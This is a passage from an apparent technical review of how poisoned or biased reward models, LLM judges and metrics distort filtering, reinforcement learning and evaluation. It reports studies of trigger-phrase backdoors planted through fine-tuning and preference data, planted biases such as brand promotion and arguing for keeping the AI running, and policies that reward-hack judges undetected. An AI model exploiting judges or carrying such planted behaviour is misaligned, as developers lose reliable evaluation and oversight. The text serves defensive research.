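The distortion was stronger when a metric was used to pick the outputs. The translation model Tower-v2-7B generated 20 candidates for each sentence. A metric then scored each candidate against the others, and the system returned the one with the best average score. This method, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, is related to best-of-N selection. The baseline was greedy decoding, which produces a single translation by choosing the most likely next word at each step.

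| Outputs picked by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy decoding) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | **88.38** | 72.55 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | **74.33** |

Picking translations with either metric raised that metric's own score and lowered the other three. The same happened with LLM judges. When Prometheus 2 picked Chinese-to-English translations, its own rating of them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET and chrF scores fell. A lower BLEU or chrF score doesn't prove that a translation is worse, though, because these metrics can penalize good wording that differs from the reference.

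Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at individual sentences, using a larger version of the same model as an example of improvement without interference. From the smaller version to the larger, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of sentences. When the researchers used COMET to pick the outputs, that share fell to about 63%, and for about a third of sentences COMET improved while chrF did not. Sentences with no change in chrF gained almost two COMET points on average. Between ordinary systems, a lead of that size would mean people preferred the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

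The distortion also affected related metrics. Picking outputs with BLEURT inflated COMET's scores relative to chrF, though less than picking with COMET did. COMET's scores were also inflated relative to human ratings. In a 2024 translation competition, a Tower system that used COMET to pick its outputs came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but not according to human raters. The organizers had based the automatic ranking on MetricX and a version of CometKiwi, so avoiding COMET itself had not prevented the distortion.

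To correct the scores, Pombal and colleagues trained a model to predict COMET's score for a translation from the scores of several other metrics. They trained it on translations that no metric had helped to pick, so it learned how the metrics normally relate. For the affected system, they replaced COMET's score with the prediction. In the small model, the predicted scores would correctly put checkpoint A ahead of B if the other scorers measured quality accurately and had no bonus for the feature. If the other scorers shared the bias, the prediction would contain it too.

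The correction produced only a small measured improvement in agreement with human rankings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, COMET scored 0.8277 over all pairs of systems and the corrected version scored 0.8278. Among the strongest systems, the correction raised agreement from 0.6775 to 0.6846. Switching to xCOMET or MetricX alone gave slightly worse agreement than keeping COMET, despite the interference. One version of the correction reached 0.8656, but it was the best of 18 versions tested on the same data, so this figure is probably too high.

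*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) took a simpler approach, using CometKiwi only to pick translations and evaluating them with five other metrics, plus human raters for English to Japanese. One of the five was xCOMET, another relative of CometKiwi, so BLEU, chrF and the human ratings are more convincing checks.

### Following two judges through training

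If a developer has a second judge, scoring every checkpoint with both is more informative than comparing them once at the end. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the origin of the plots that many later papers use for this. Its reference judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels and optimized policies against the proxies. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and g and h for constants fitted to the data, the reference score followed

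- d · (g − h·d) for best-of-N selection,
- d · (g − h·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Both expressions rise and then fall, and the one for best-of-N selection peaks at d = g/(2h). The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The proxy's own score did not indicate the peak. A KL penalty had the same effect on the reference score as stopping early, which helps only if the developer knows when to stop.

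Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on how much a policy's score from the reference judge can improve with a given number of comparisons. In an idealized setting, the gain grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy and M is the number of comparisons. For their largest dataset of 300,000 comparisons, log M is about 12.6. Allowing a KL divergence much larger than that can raise the proxy's score, but the data can't support a matching gain in quality. Extra data helps slowly, because doubling the attainable gain requires raising M to the fourth power. The result assumes that the labels come from the reference judge, so it is a best case for a poisoned dataset.

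A falling reference curve is a clear warning, but a planted bias may not produce one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that independent noise in a proxy only slows the rise in true quality. A fall requires another cause, such as answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. A planted bonus that does not lower quality also leaves the reference curve rising. In the small model, quality keeps improving as the KL penalty weakens, and the gap between the two scores grows by at most b, which is hard to interpret because judges rarely use the same scale. The curves move in opposite directions only if the feature lowers quality faster than training raises it, as it does between checkpoints A and B.

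Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed such a divergence with LLM judges. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a separate medical benchmark and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. Claude was too expensive to supply the training reward, at 20 times the cost per token. The score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%, while the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell to about 28%. In a similar run on science questions, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak. In both runs, the training judge's score rose on prompts that were not used in training.

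Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this pattern because it would shift that judge's curve by a constant. This holds for a judge that is equally generous to every policy, but a fixed preference for a feature adds b times the feature's share, which grows as the feature spreads. Likewise, if Claude, the reference judge, marked down some harmless habit that the policy was acquiring, its curve could fall while quality held steady. The team recognizes that errors can change with the policy, so they also examined which criteria GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted. They found signs of template-like shortcuts, which support their explanation.

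As a remedy, they left a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every step. This reduced the later decline but barely changed the peak. On the medical benchmark, Claude's highest score was 31.2% without the remedy and 31.5% with the better version of it. A developer with access to the second judge could have gained nearly as much by stopping at the right checkpoint.

The starkest recent divergence comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write short stories, using judges that compared two stories at a time. They rated each checkpoint with Elo, the system that ranks chess players from wins and losses. One 4-billion-parameter policy learned from a judge of the same size that reasoned before giving a verdict:

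| Rated by | Step 320 | Step 460 | Implied chance that the later version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own judge | 1808 | 1972 | 72% |
| Reference judge | 803 | 502 | 15% |

The two judges' ratings come from separate calculations, so only the changes within each row can be compared. A developer relying on the training judge would have kept the later version, which the reference judge rated far below the earlier one. The figures are approximate. The reference rating fell by 76 points in the last ten steps alone. The overall decline was also unusually large. Across eight matched settings, policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, while those trained by judges that gave only a verdict lost an average of 60.

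Raychev and colleagues do not claim that people would have liked the later stories less. Their reference judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes, matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. The policies and their judges were also Qwen3 models, and the judges were trained on the reference judge's labels.

The same experiments provide direct evidence that the reference judge missed something. Another policy, trained with a verdict-only judge, received a much higher reference rating, but at its peak 94% of its stories began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect that hundreds of others open identically.

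## What happens when the three jobs are joined

In the small model, a poisoned filter raises the share of answers with the planted feature from 5% to 19.6%, and reinforcement learning with the same reward model raises it from 5% to 28%. In a pipeline with both steps, whether the two effects multiply depends on what the policy learns from the filtered answers.

### Two results from the same arithmetic

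Suppose fine-tuning reproduces the filtered answers exactly, so that the policy writes each kept answer as often as it appears in the fine-tuning set and never writes a rejected one. The filter kept ordinary answers with a quality above 1.5 and answers with the feature with a quality above 0.5. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.5 then multiplies the probability of each remaining answer by a factor proportional to e^(2r). Adding up the results for each group gives

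- with the feature: 0.05 · e⁴ · Φ(1.5),
- without it: 0.95 · e² · Φ(0.5),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Dividing one by the other,

odds of the feature = (0.05 / 0.95) · e² · Φ(1.5) / Φ(0.5) = 0.0526 × 7.39 × 1.35 = 0.525,

which is a share of 34%. The filter contributes only the factor of 1.35.

The filter contributes so little because it lets in weaker answers that have the feature. Among the kept answers, those with the feature have an average quality of 1.14, and the others 1.94. The bonus raises the first group's average score to 2.14, only 0.2 above the others. Their lead was a full point before filtering, so reinforcement learning now has much less to amplify.

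Now suppose the policy learns the feature as a style, such as a closing phrase that it adds to 19.6% of its answers whether they are good or bad. The feature is then worth a full point again, and

odds of the feature = 0.243 × 7.39 = 1.80,

a share of 64%. Adding the two separate increases, 14.6 and 23.0 percentage points, would have given about 43%. Exact reproduction falls short of that sum and style goes well beyond it.

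| Pipeline | Exact reproduction | Feature learned as a style |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned filter only | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| Poisoned reward only | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Poisoned filter, then a clean reward | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Poisoned filter, then the same poisoned reward | 34.4% | 64.2% |

The results under the two assumptions differ most in the third row. A clean reward model scores only quality, so under exact reproduction it removes the weaker answers that the filter let in, and the feature almost returns to its original rate. If the policy has instead learned a style, a clean reward does not penalize it.

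The third job, evaluation, adds its own error. When the shared reward model scores the finished policy, the spread of the feature accounts for 0.29 points of the measured gain under exact reproduction and 0.59 points under style. Evaluating with the shared model also favors the filter based on it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves that, for a given policy and number of samples, no filter can beat a reward model's own selection when that reward model scores the results. In the small model, the poisoned filter's choices score 1.98 on the poisoned scale and an unbiased filter's choices score 1.91, even though the unbiased filter's choices are better by 0.08 points of quality.

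### Which assumption fits real policies

Theoretical work often assumes exact reproduction, and Wei and Zhang list this assumption among the limitations of their proofs. There is some evidence that fine-tuning preserves a link between a feature and quality. To build their test policy, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on good answers containing the word "AI" and bad answers without it. The policy learned the link. When GPT-4.1 ranked four of its answers to each prompt, those with the word ranked 1.73 on average and those without it 2.59. But the bad answers in the training data told users to do harmful things, which is a much cruder difference than a 0.8-point gap in quality between two sets of decent answers.

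Other results look more like style. In the third round of the attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues, some policies praised the chosen entity in reply to almost any prompt. OpenAI's goblins turned up in samples without the personality that had earned the reward. Neither case included a measurement of whether the answers with the feature were still worse than the rest, which is what matters here. A developer could measure this by having an unbiased judge score the policy's answers after fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. A gap of about 0.8 points would point to the 34% figure, and no gap would point to the 64% figure.

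Both calculations assume that reinforcement learning reaches its optimum, but real training may never find a rare feature. GRPO can reward the feature only in mixed groups, where some answers have it and others don't, and the filter also makes these groups more common. With groups of eight, it raises their share from 34% to 83%. For a feature that starts in one answer per thousand, a filter with the same effect on the odds raises the share from 0.8% to 3.6%. Wang and colleagues suggested that two of their runs showed no hacking because the rewarded feature was too rare, and a poisoned filter would make it less rare. Khalifa and colleagues' cheating experiment also fits this account, since fewer than 200 leaked examples were enough to start cheating in models that had not discovered it through reinforcement learning alone.

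### Poisoning two stages at once

The best direct evidence on combined poisoning comes from Sanderson and colleagues, who attacked fine-tuning and preference training separately and then together. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the model refused a harmful request. In the poisoned version, some of these requests contained a trigger phrase and the model complied. The team then trained the models with either DPO or PPO on a public set of harmlessness comparisons, after reversing some labels on prompts that contained the same phrase. They counted how often the final model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and treated nonsense as a failure.

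Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the fine-tuned models comply with triggered requests more than 90% of the time. Clean DPO or clean PPO then brought compliance close to zero at every model size. PPO also produced almost no harmful answers when the fine-tuning data was clean and 5% of the reward model's comparisons were reversed. Poisoning both the fine-tuning data and the reward model made the larger models comply with triggered requests. For the Llama model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals, about 22 examples, was enough to clearly lower the scores that an unpoisoned reward model gave to answers to triggered prompts.

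The formula for the optimum would predict this, since a policy that starts with almost no harmful answers gives PPO little to amplify. Sanderson and colleagues also used a KL penalty of 0.3, 30 times Meta's setting for its smaller chatbots. The two numbers are hard to compare because the reward scales differ, but a strong penalty would help explain why the poisoned reward failed when used alone.

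The evidence is weaker for the smallest model, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen, than for the larger ones. The text describes it as entirely resistant, even with 10% of the reward model's comparisons poisoned, but a caption attributes a set of successful combined attacks to it.

DPO needed less help from fine-tuning. The team tried several ways of dividing the poison between the two datasets:

| Refusals poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Harmful answers to triggered prompts |
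|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the effects under DPO additive, because more poison in one dataset can make up for less in the other. The effects aren't strictly additive, since poisoned refusals contributed nothing by themselves. The percentages also refer to datasets of different sizes, so a total of 1.5% can represent different numbers of examples.

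A poisoned reward model used as both filter and training signal could select harmful answers to triggered prompts for the fine-tuning set and then reward them during training. This is an inference, because Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the two datasets directly and had no filter. Prompts with the trigger would have to reach the filter, and the policy would have to sometimes give harmful answers, since the filter can only select from sampled answers. Only the second condition would apply to a bias without a trigger.

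A shared reward model would also remove the need to coordinate trigger phrases, because the trigger would automatically be the same in both jobs. When two attackers used different phrases, they barely helped each other. Under PPO, the fine-tuning attacker's phrase had no measurable effect on the Llama model's answers, and the reward model attacker's phrase had almost none. Under DPO, each phrase worked separately, and the later one dominated when a prompt contained both.

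A further experiment suggests that clean DPO before PPO can stop an earlier backdoor from persisting. The team ran fine-tuning, DPO and PPO in sequence, with a poisoned reward model in the last stage. Clean DPO largely removed the backdoor from fine-tuning, and PPO could not restore it, but a backdoor added during DPO survived. This suggests that clean preference training can eliminate a backdoor from the first stage, whereas Sanderson and colleagues describe such training as only deactivating it. Their two-stage runs had a poisoned reward model working against the removal from the start, so they don't show that a dormant backdoor was reactivated.

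They left GRPO out of the experiments, arguing that it is robust by construction because it uses rule-based rewards and no preference labels. GRPO is often used that way, but the algorithm only compares scores within a group, and those scores can come from any source. Wang and colleagues and Kim and Choi both trained with GRPO, and several of their policies picked up a bias from the judge that scored them, in some cases a judge fine-tuned on preferences. The protection against poisoned comparisons comes from using a program to check answers, not from GRPO.

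### Several rounds

Developers seldom stop after one pass. The finished policy becomes the next starting point, writes new candidates for the filter, and goes through reinforcement learning again. If each cycle measures the KL penalty from its own starting policy, and the developer raises the filter's cut-off by two points per cycle to keep up with better answers, the small model gives:

| Share of answers with the feature | Reinforcement learning only | Both steps, exact reproduction | Both steps, feature as a style |
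|---|---|---|---|
| After one cycle | 28.0% | 34.4% | 64.2% |
| After two cycles | 74.2% | 79.5% | 98.4% |
| After three cycles | 95.5% | 96.6% | Over 99.9% |

Under exact reproduction, repeated filtering hardly matters. An answer that clears the latest cut-off would also have cleared the earlier, lower ones, so the filters together multiply the odds by 1.35 however many there are. Under style, each filter multiplies the odds by another 4.6. But the first column is more worrying, because reinforcement learning spreads the feature to nearly every answer by the third cycle without any filter. Combining the jobs speeds up this spread, but repeated reinforcement learning would complete it anyway.

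Between cycles, the developer also uses the shared score to choose a checkpoint. In the earlier example, checkpoint B scored higher than checkpoint A, although A was better. The feature appeared in 60% of B's answers and 5% of A's. One further round of reinforcement learning at β = 0.5 would raise B's share to 92% and A's to 28%.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) showed that repeatedly retraining a model on outputs chosen by a reward model maximizes the expected reward. The proof holds whatever the reward model favors. A year later, Wei and Zhang worked out when malicious users' choices would undermine this result for honest users. The honest users' average reward, measured as e^r, keeps rising if it is positively correlated with the malicious users' reward across the model's outputs. If the correlation is negative, the increase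 is no longer guaranteed.

The experiment used an image generator that produced 50,000 small pictures per round and trained on 25,000 that a reward model had helped select. The simulated users liked airplanes best, and with honest labels the share of airplanes grew. When 20% of the labels were reversed, chosen to do the most damage, the generator ended up producing mainly the classes that users liked least, such as horses and ships, and the average reward fell every round. Reversing the same number of labels at random had a milder and less predictable effect. The pictures looked about as good as before, so a check of image quality would not have detected the change.

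A planted bonus is harder to notice than that attack. A score that adds a bonus to quality still correlates positively with quality, so by the same condition the answers should keep improving while the feature that earns the bonus spreads.

The policy that each round of training starts from makes a large difference. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds without an attacker, using a 7-billion-parameter reference judge in place of human annotators. In each round, the judge labeled new answers from the latest policy, and the team trained a new reward model on the labels. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned policy was the most robust choice. Policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and in one configuration the judge's average score never rose above zero in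 the last two rounds.

In the small model, a restart returns the feature to 5%, so repeating the cycle does no further damage, provided the developer also discards the old policy's answers. Meta, by contrast, reused the best answers from earlier versions to fix its chatbot's rhyming.

Wolf and colleagues also found that training each new reward model on all the preference data collected so far worked clearly better than using only the latest batch, at moderate distances from the starting policy. This makes sense when nobody has tampered with the labels. But if some of the early pairs are poisoned, they stay in the training data for every later reward model. Wolf and colleagues had no poisoned labels, so they couldn't measure the harm this would do.

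### When the policy writes the next preference data

A feedback loop forms when developers train the next reward model on comparisons between the policy's own answers. If the policy's better answers share some feature, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to that feature, even if no annotator prefers it. Hahm and colleagues call this danger "alignment tampering".

GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best answer was paired with the worst. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the winner contained the word "AI", and in 0.1% only the loser did. This imbalance did not come from a preference for the word, since GPT-4.1 chose the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two answers had similar content. Twenty people who chose the best and worst answers to 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, with "AI" appearing only in the winner in 36.1% of pairs and only in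 the loser in 1.3%. The labels were accurate, but they recorded only which answer won, so a reward model trained on them could learn to reward quality, the word, or both.

The method also worked with nine more serious biases, such as promoting Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, claiming that women are superior to men, and arguing for keeping the AI running. Best-of-N selection made all nine more frequent.

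In these experiments the policy contributed to the spread of the bias, because its answers with the feature really were better. To isolate the reward model's effect, Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on the skewed comparisons and used them with PPO on two policies that had no such link between the feature and answer quality. By the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the share of answers containing the word had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Both increases were much smaller than the rise to 100% in the policy that had produced the comparisons. The models differ in size and family, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much that policy contributed.

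Retraining the reward model eventually reduced the bias. In each of five rounds, the team took the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank its answers to 2,560 new prompts, added the resulting pairs to the old ones and trained a new reward model. They then restarted reinforcement learning from the initial policy.

| Round | Only the winner has "AI" | Both answers have it | Only the loser has it |
|---|---|---|---|
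| 1 | 41.2% | 3.1% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 28.5% | 34.4% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 49.7% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 59.4% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 64.5% | 0.04% |

The word spread about as fast in rounds 2 and 3 as in round 1. It spread more slowly in round 4 and much more slowly in round 5, but the improvement in quality slowed too.

Hahm and colleagues attribute the change to the falling share of pairs in which only the winner contains the word "AI", but that can't be the full explanation. The number of such pairs rose from about 2,100 to 2,600 as the dataset tripled over the five rounds, and almost no pairs contradicted them. In the Bradley–Terry loss, a fixed bonus for the word cancels out when both answers contain it, so the new pairs give no evidence against the bonus. They may have helped indirectly, because comparing good and bad answers that all contain "AI" teaches a reward model to judge quality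 without relying on the word. Quality can then explain why the winners in the older pairs were preferred, too.

The same cancellation limits how well honest labels can correct a planted bias. Only pairs in which exactly one answer has the feature are informative. In the small model, these make up 9.5% of random pairs when 5% of answers have the feature, 46% when 64% do, and 4% when 98% do. The best time to collect new comparisons is therefore while the feature is spreading, before nearly every answer has it.

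The correction also depends on who supplies the labels. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word, but if the shared reward model labeled the new pairs, its successor would learn the same bonus for the word along with its other preferences, and retraining would not remove the bias.

In this study, GPT-4.1 both labeled the comparisons and judged the win rates, so some of the reported improvement in quality could be a closer match to GPT-4.1's preferences. The team compared GPT-4.1's judgments with those of models from Google and Anthropic and found fairly strong agreement. In the human survey, GPT-4.1 ranked the answer people liked best above the one they liked least for 75% of prompts.

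Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between the word and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces anything similar. They tried to detect the link by sampling 512 answers per prompt and testing whether the model's internal representations fell into separate high-scoring and low-scoring groups. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampering policy and two for an ordinary one, and the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was the trigger, "can you". But fewer than half of the flagged prompts contained the trigger, so the test is more useful for spotting a suspect policy than for identifying the prompts responsible.

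### One party behind the training data and the test

The closest experiment on shaping both training and evaluation used datasets, not a reward model. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who publishes training data, a benchmark, or both, and wants developers to adopt the poisoned data because it raises their scores. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, to answer multiple-choice questions, classify the sentiment of tweets, and answer harmless requests on sensitive topics. They tested each model and task in five scenarios. In all 30 combinations, the benchmark score rose and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs.

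In the scenario with control over both datasets, the attacker put the backdoor only in the training data. The training and test data also shared a cue. For the multiple-choice questions, the wording of the instructions gave away the position of the right answer. Comparing this with an attack on the training data alone shows what control of the test adds:

| Multiple-choice questions | Benchmark score before and after | Backdoor success |
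|---|---|---|
| Qwen, poisoned training data, honest test | 61.3% → 63.6% | 95.8% |
| Qwen, attacker controls both | 62.8% → 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Gemma, poisoned training data, honest test | 55.5% → 59.1% | 100% |
| Gemma, attacker controls both | 56.1% → 99.8% | 100% |

The backdoor hardly depended on control of the test, which mainly made a small improvement look spectacular. The sentiment task showed the same pattern, but the requests on sensitive topics did not. For those requests, the cue was a neutral opening sentence, and the scores rose less than with an uncompromised test.

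With a shared reward model, a planted bonus would raise the score through the behavior the attacker wants, whereas Wu and colleagues used one feature to raise the score and another to trigger the backdoor. Their scenarios in which developers reused a poisoned test set for training are closer to this. On the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, the answer key listed the attacker's answers as correct, so learning the backdoor improved the score. It could add only a little because just 5% of the multiple-choice questions and 10% of the tweets were poisoned, and most of the improvement came from training on the test.

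Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once, and nearly all their results come from ordinary fine-tuning. They also tried DPO with 10% of the pairs poisoned to make the model express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to rank the attacker's answer higher in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, but gave such answers to only 30% and 7% of new prompts. Sanderson and colleagues reached 100% with 2% of pairs poisoned, using a fixed trigger phrase and a different behavior. A model can evidently learn to rank an answer higher without reliably producing it, and how closely its output follows the learned ranking varies a great deal between attacks.

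No published experiment appears to have used one deliberately poisoned reward model to filter the data, supply the reward and score the result. Peng and colleagues gave one model all three jobs but had no attacker. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned a filter, but they also poisoned the fine-tuning data and did not go on to reinforcement learning.

Four runs would test the claim of compounding directly, combining a clean or poisoned reward model as the filter with a clean or poisoned one as the reward. The experimenters would measure how often the feature appears after each stage, then score the final policies with both the poisoned reward model and a reference judge. The run with a poisoned filter and a clean reward would be the most informative. If the feature faded, as the backdoor did under clean PPO, the poisoned filter would matter mainly when the reward was also poisoned. If the feature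 persisted, replacing the reward model after filtering would not be enough to remove it.

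## Checks that do not share the reward model's bias

In the earlier example, the shared reward model ranked checkpoint B above checkpoint A because B showed the planted feature in 60% of its answers and A in 5%. A second judge that gave no bonus for the feature would pick A. Real judges often share some biases, so a developer needs to know how much of the planted bias a second judge can have before it also picks B.

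### How independent a second judge must be

Suppose the second judge gives the feature a bonus of s·b, where s is the fraction of the planted bias that it shares. B's answers are worse by 0.20 on average, and the feature's share is higher by 0.55. With b = 1, this judge measures

B's lead over A = −0.20 + 0.55·s.

The lead is positive if s is greater than 0.20/0.55, or about 0.36. A judge with half the reward model's bias therefore picks B, by 0.075 points. If B's answers were worse by only 0.05, the threshold would fall to about 0.09, and even a judge with a tenth of the bias would pick B.

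Averaging the two judges' scores wastes much of the second judge's value. Even if the second judge has no bias, the average has s = 0.5, and B wins. A developer learns more by keeping the scores separate and looking at where they disagree.

The second judge can be fairly inaccurate as long as its errors are unrelated to the feature, because such errors average out over many answers. In the small model, A's lead of 0.20 reaches two standard errors at about 200 answers from each checkpoint with a perfect judge. With a judge whose random errors vary as much as quality itself, it takes about 400, which is still easy to collect.

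### Why judges make the same mistakes

Developers often test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to rate the results. Casper and colleagues argued in 2023 that failures in training and evaluation will then be correlated, because the reward model's training labels also came from human approval. They recommended combining several safeguards that fail in different ways, and warned that such safeguards may be hard to find.

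The most direct way for two judges to share a planted bias is through shared preference data. Reward models trained on the same poisoned pairs can all learn the bonus, which puts s close to 1. Splitting the dataset at random leaves about the same proportion of poisoned pairs in each half, so the second judge's data has to come from a different source.

A check can also share the reward model's bias if both were built from the same base model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to make 25 reward models. When one of these reward models picked the best of several answers, others with the same base scored its picks higher than reward models with a different base did. Larger models showed the same gap.

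Judges can also share instructions or a teacher, a model whose verdicts or reasoning they learned to reproduce. If several LLM judges use the same rubric and it rewards the wrong thing, they can all make the same mistake even if their weights are very different.

The judge's relation to the policy also matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models of their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

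Choosing judges from different companies may not be enough. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make mistakes on the same preference pairs. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. Pairs of one frontier model and one small open model had a correlation of just 0.07. A weaker judge can therefore add more new information than another strong one.

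Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain part of the figure for the frontier models, since accurate judges would all appear to err on those pairs. Flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the result for the ten weaker judges, but a few bad labels would have a much larger effect on judges that err on only 8% of pairs.

The pattern extends beyond chat models acting as judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models from two vendors, which are another kind of judge. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and the LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

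None of these correlations measures s. They summarize all of a judge's mistakes, while the planted bonus in the small model reverses only 2.5% of random pairs, so two judges could have almost independent errors overall and still favor the same company. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority votes became less reliable. For this case, they propose ranking decisions by how many judges outside the affected group support them. This requires knowing which judges are affected, and they suggest identifying them with a small set of examples whose labels the developer trusts.

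### Evidence that another judge helps

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow complex instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash grading answers against a rubric. They then compared the untrained and trained models on 81 prompts, using both Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini:

| | Gemini 3 Flash (training judge) | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.756 → 0.795 | 0.772 → 0.795 |
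| Answers that met every criterion | 21 → 30 | 25 → 26 |

With Gemini, the training judge, grading, perfect answers were 43% more common after training. With GPT-5.4-mini grading, there was only one more than before. This difference suggests that the improvement was specific to Gemini, but the models from before and after training both wrote new answers for GPT-5.4-mini to grade. The answers therefore changed along with the judge, and Rao and Callison-Burch call the comparison inconclusive. They had also chosen this checkpoint because it scored highest of ten on the same 81 prompts, so some of the improvement would probably have disappeared with new answers even if Gemini had graded them.

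Grading the same saved answers again with an unrelated judge avoids this problem. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen3 model on medical questions, each with a different judge supplying the reward. They scored the resulting answers first with GPT-4o-mini, one of the training judges, and then with GLM-5.3-Flash, which comes from an unrelated model family.

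| Judge that supplied the reward | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | −0.7 |

GPT-4o-mini scored the policy trained with itself as judge highest, narrowly ahead of the one trained with DeepSeek as judge. GLM scored the DeepSeek policy highest, by more than two points. The two policies trained with GPT judges lost the most when GLM replaced GPT-4o-mini as evaluator. One of those judges was a different GPT model from GPT-4o-mini, which is consistent with a bias toward the same model family. GLM may have its own biases, but it was not used to train any of these policies.

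A panel of strong judges can show when a policy starts exploiting a weak judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of rubric criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

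Those panel judges used the same rubrics as the training judge, so Mahmoud and colleagues also had them compare the trained and untrained models without a rubric. For the medical policy trained by the stronger judge, the three-model panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. The panel rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

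This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. More judges would not have revealed this if they all used the same rubrics. Similarly, if an attacker added a criterion to a rubric, every judge that applied it faithfully could have an s close to 1.

### An exploit that also fooled the reference judge

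The strongest warning against relying on a second judge comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match its scores. Some learned only the scores, while others, called reasoning judges, also learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning.

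Policies trained by the score-only judges showed the familiar divergence, with near-perfect scores from the training judge and falling scores from the reference judge. Policies trained by the reasoning judges scored well with both, so a developer comparing the two judges' scores would have seen no warning and concluded that training had worked.

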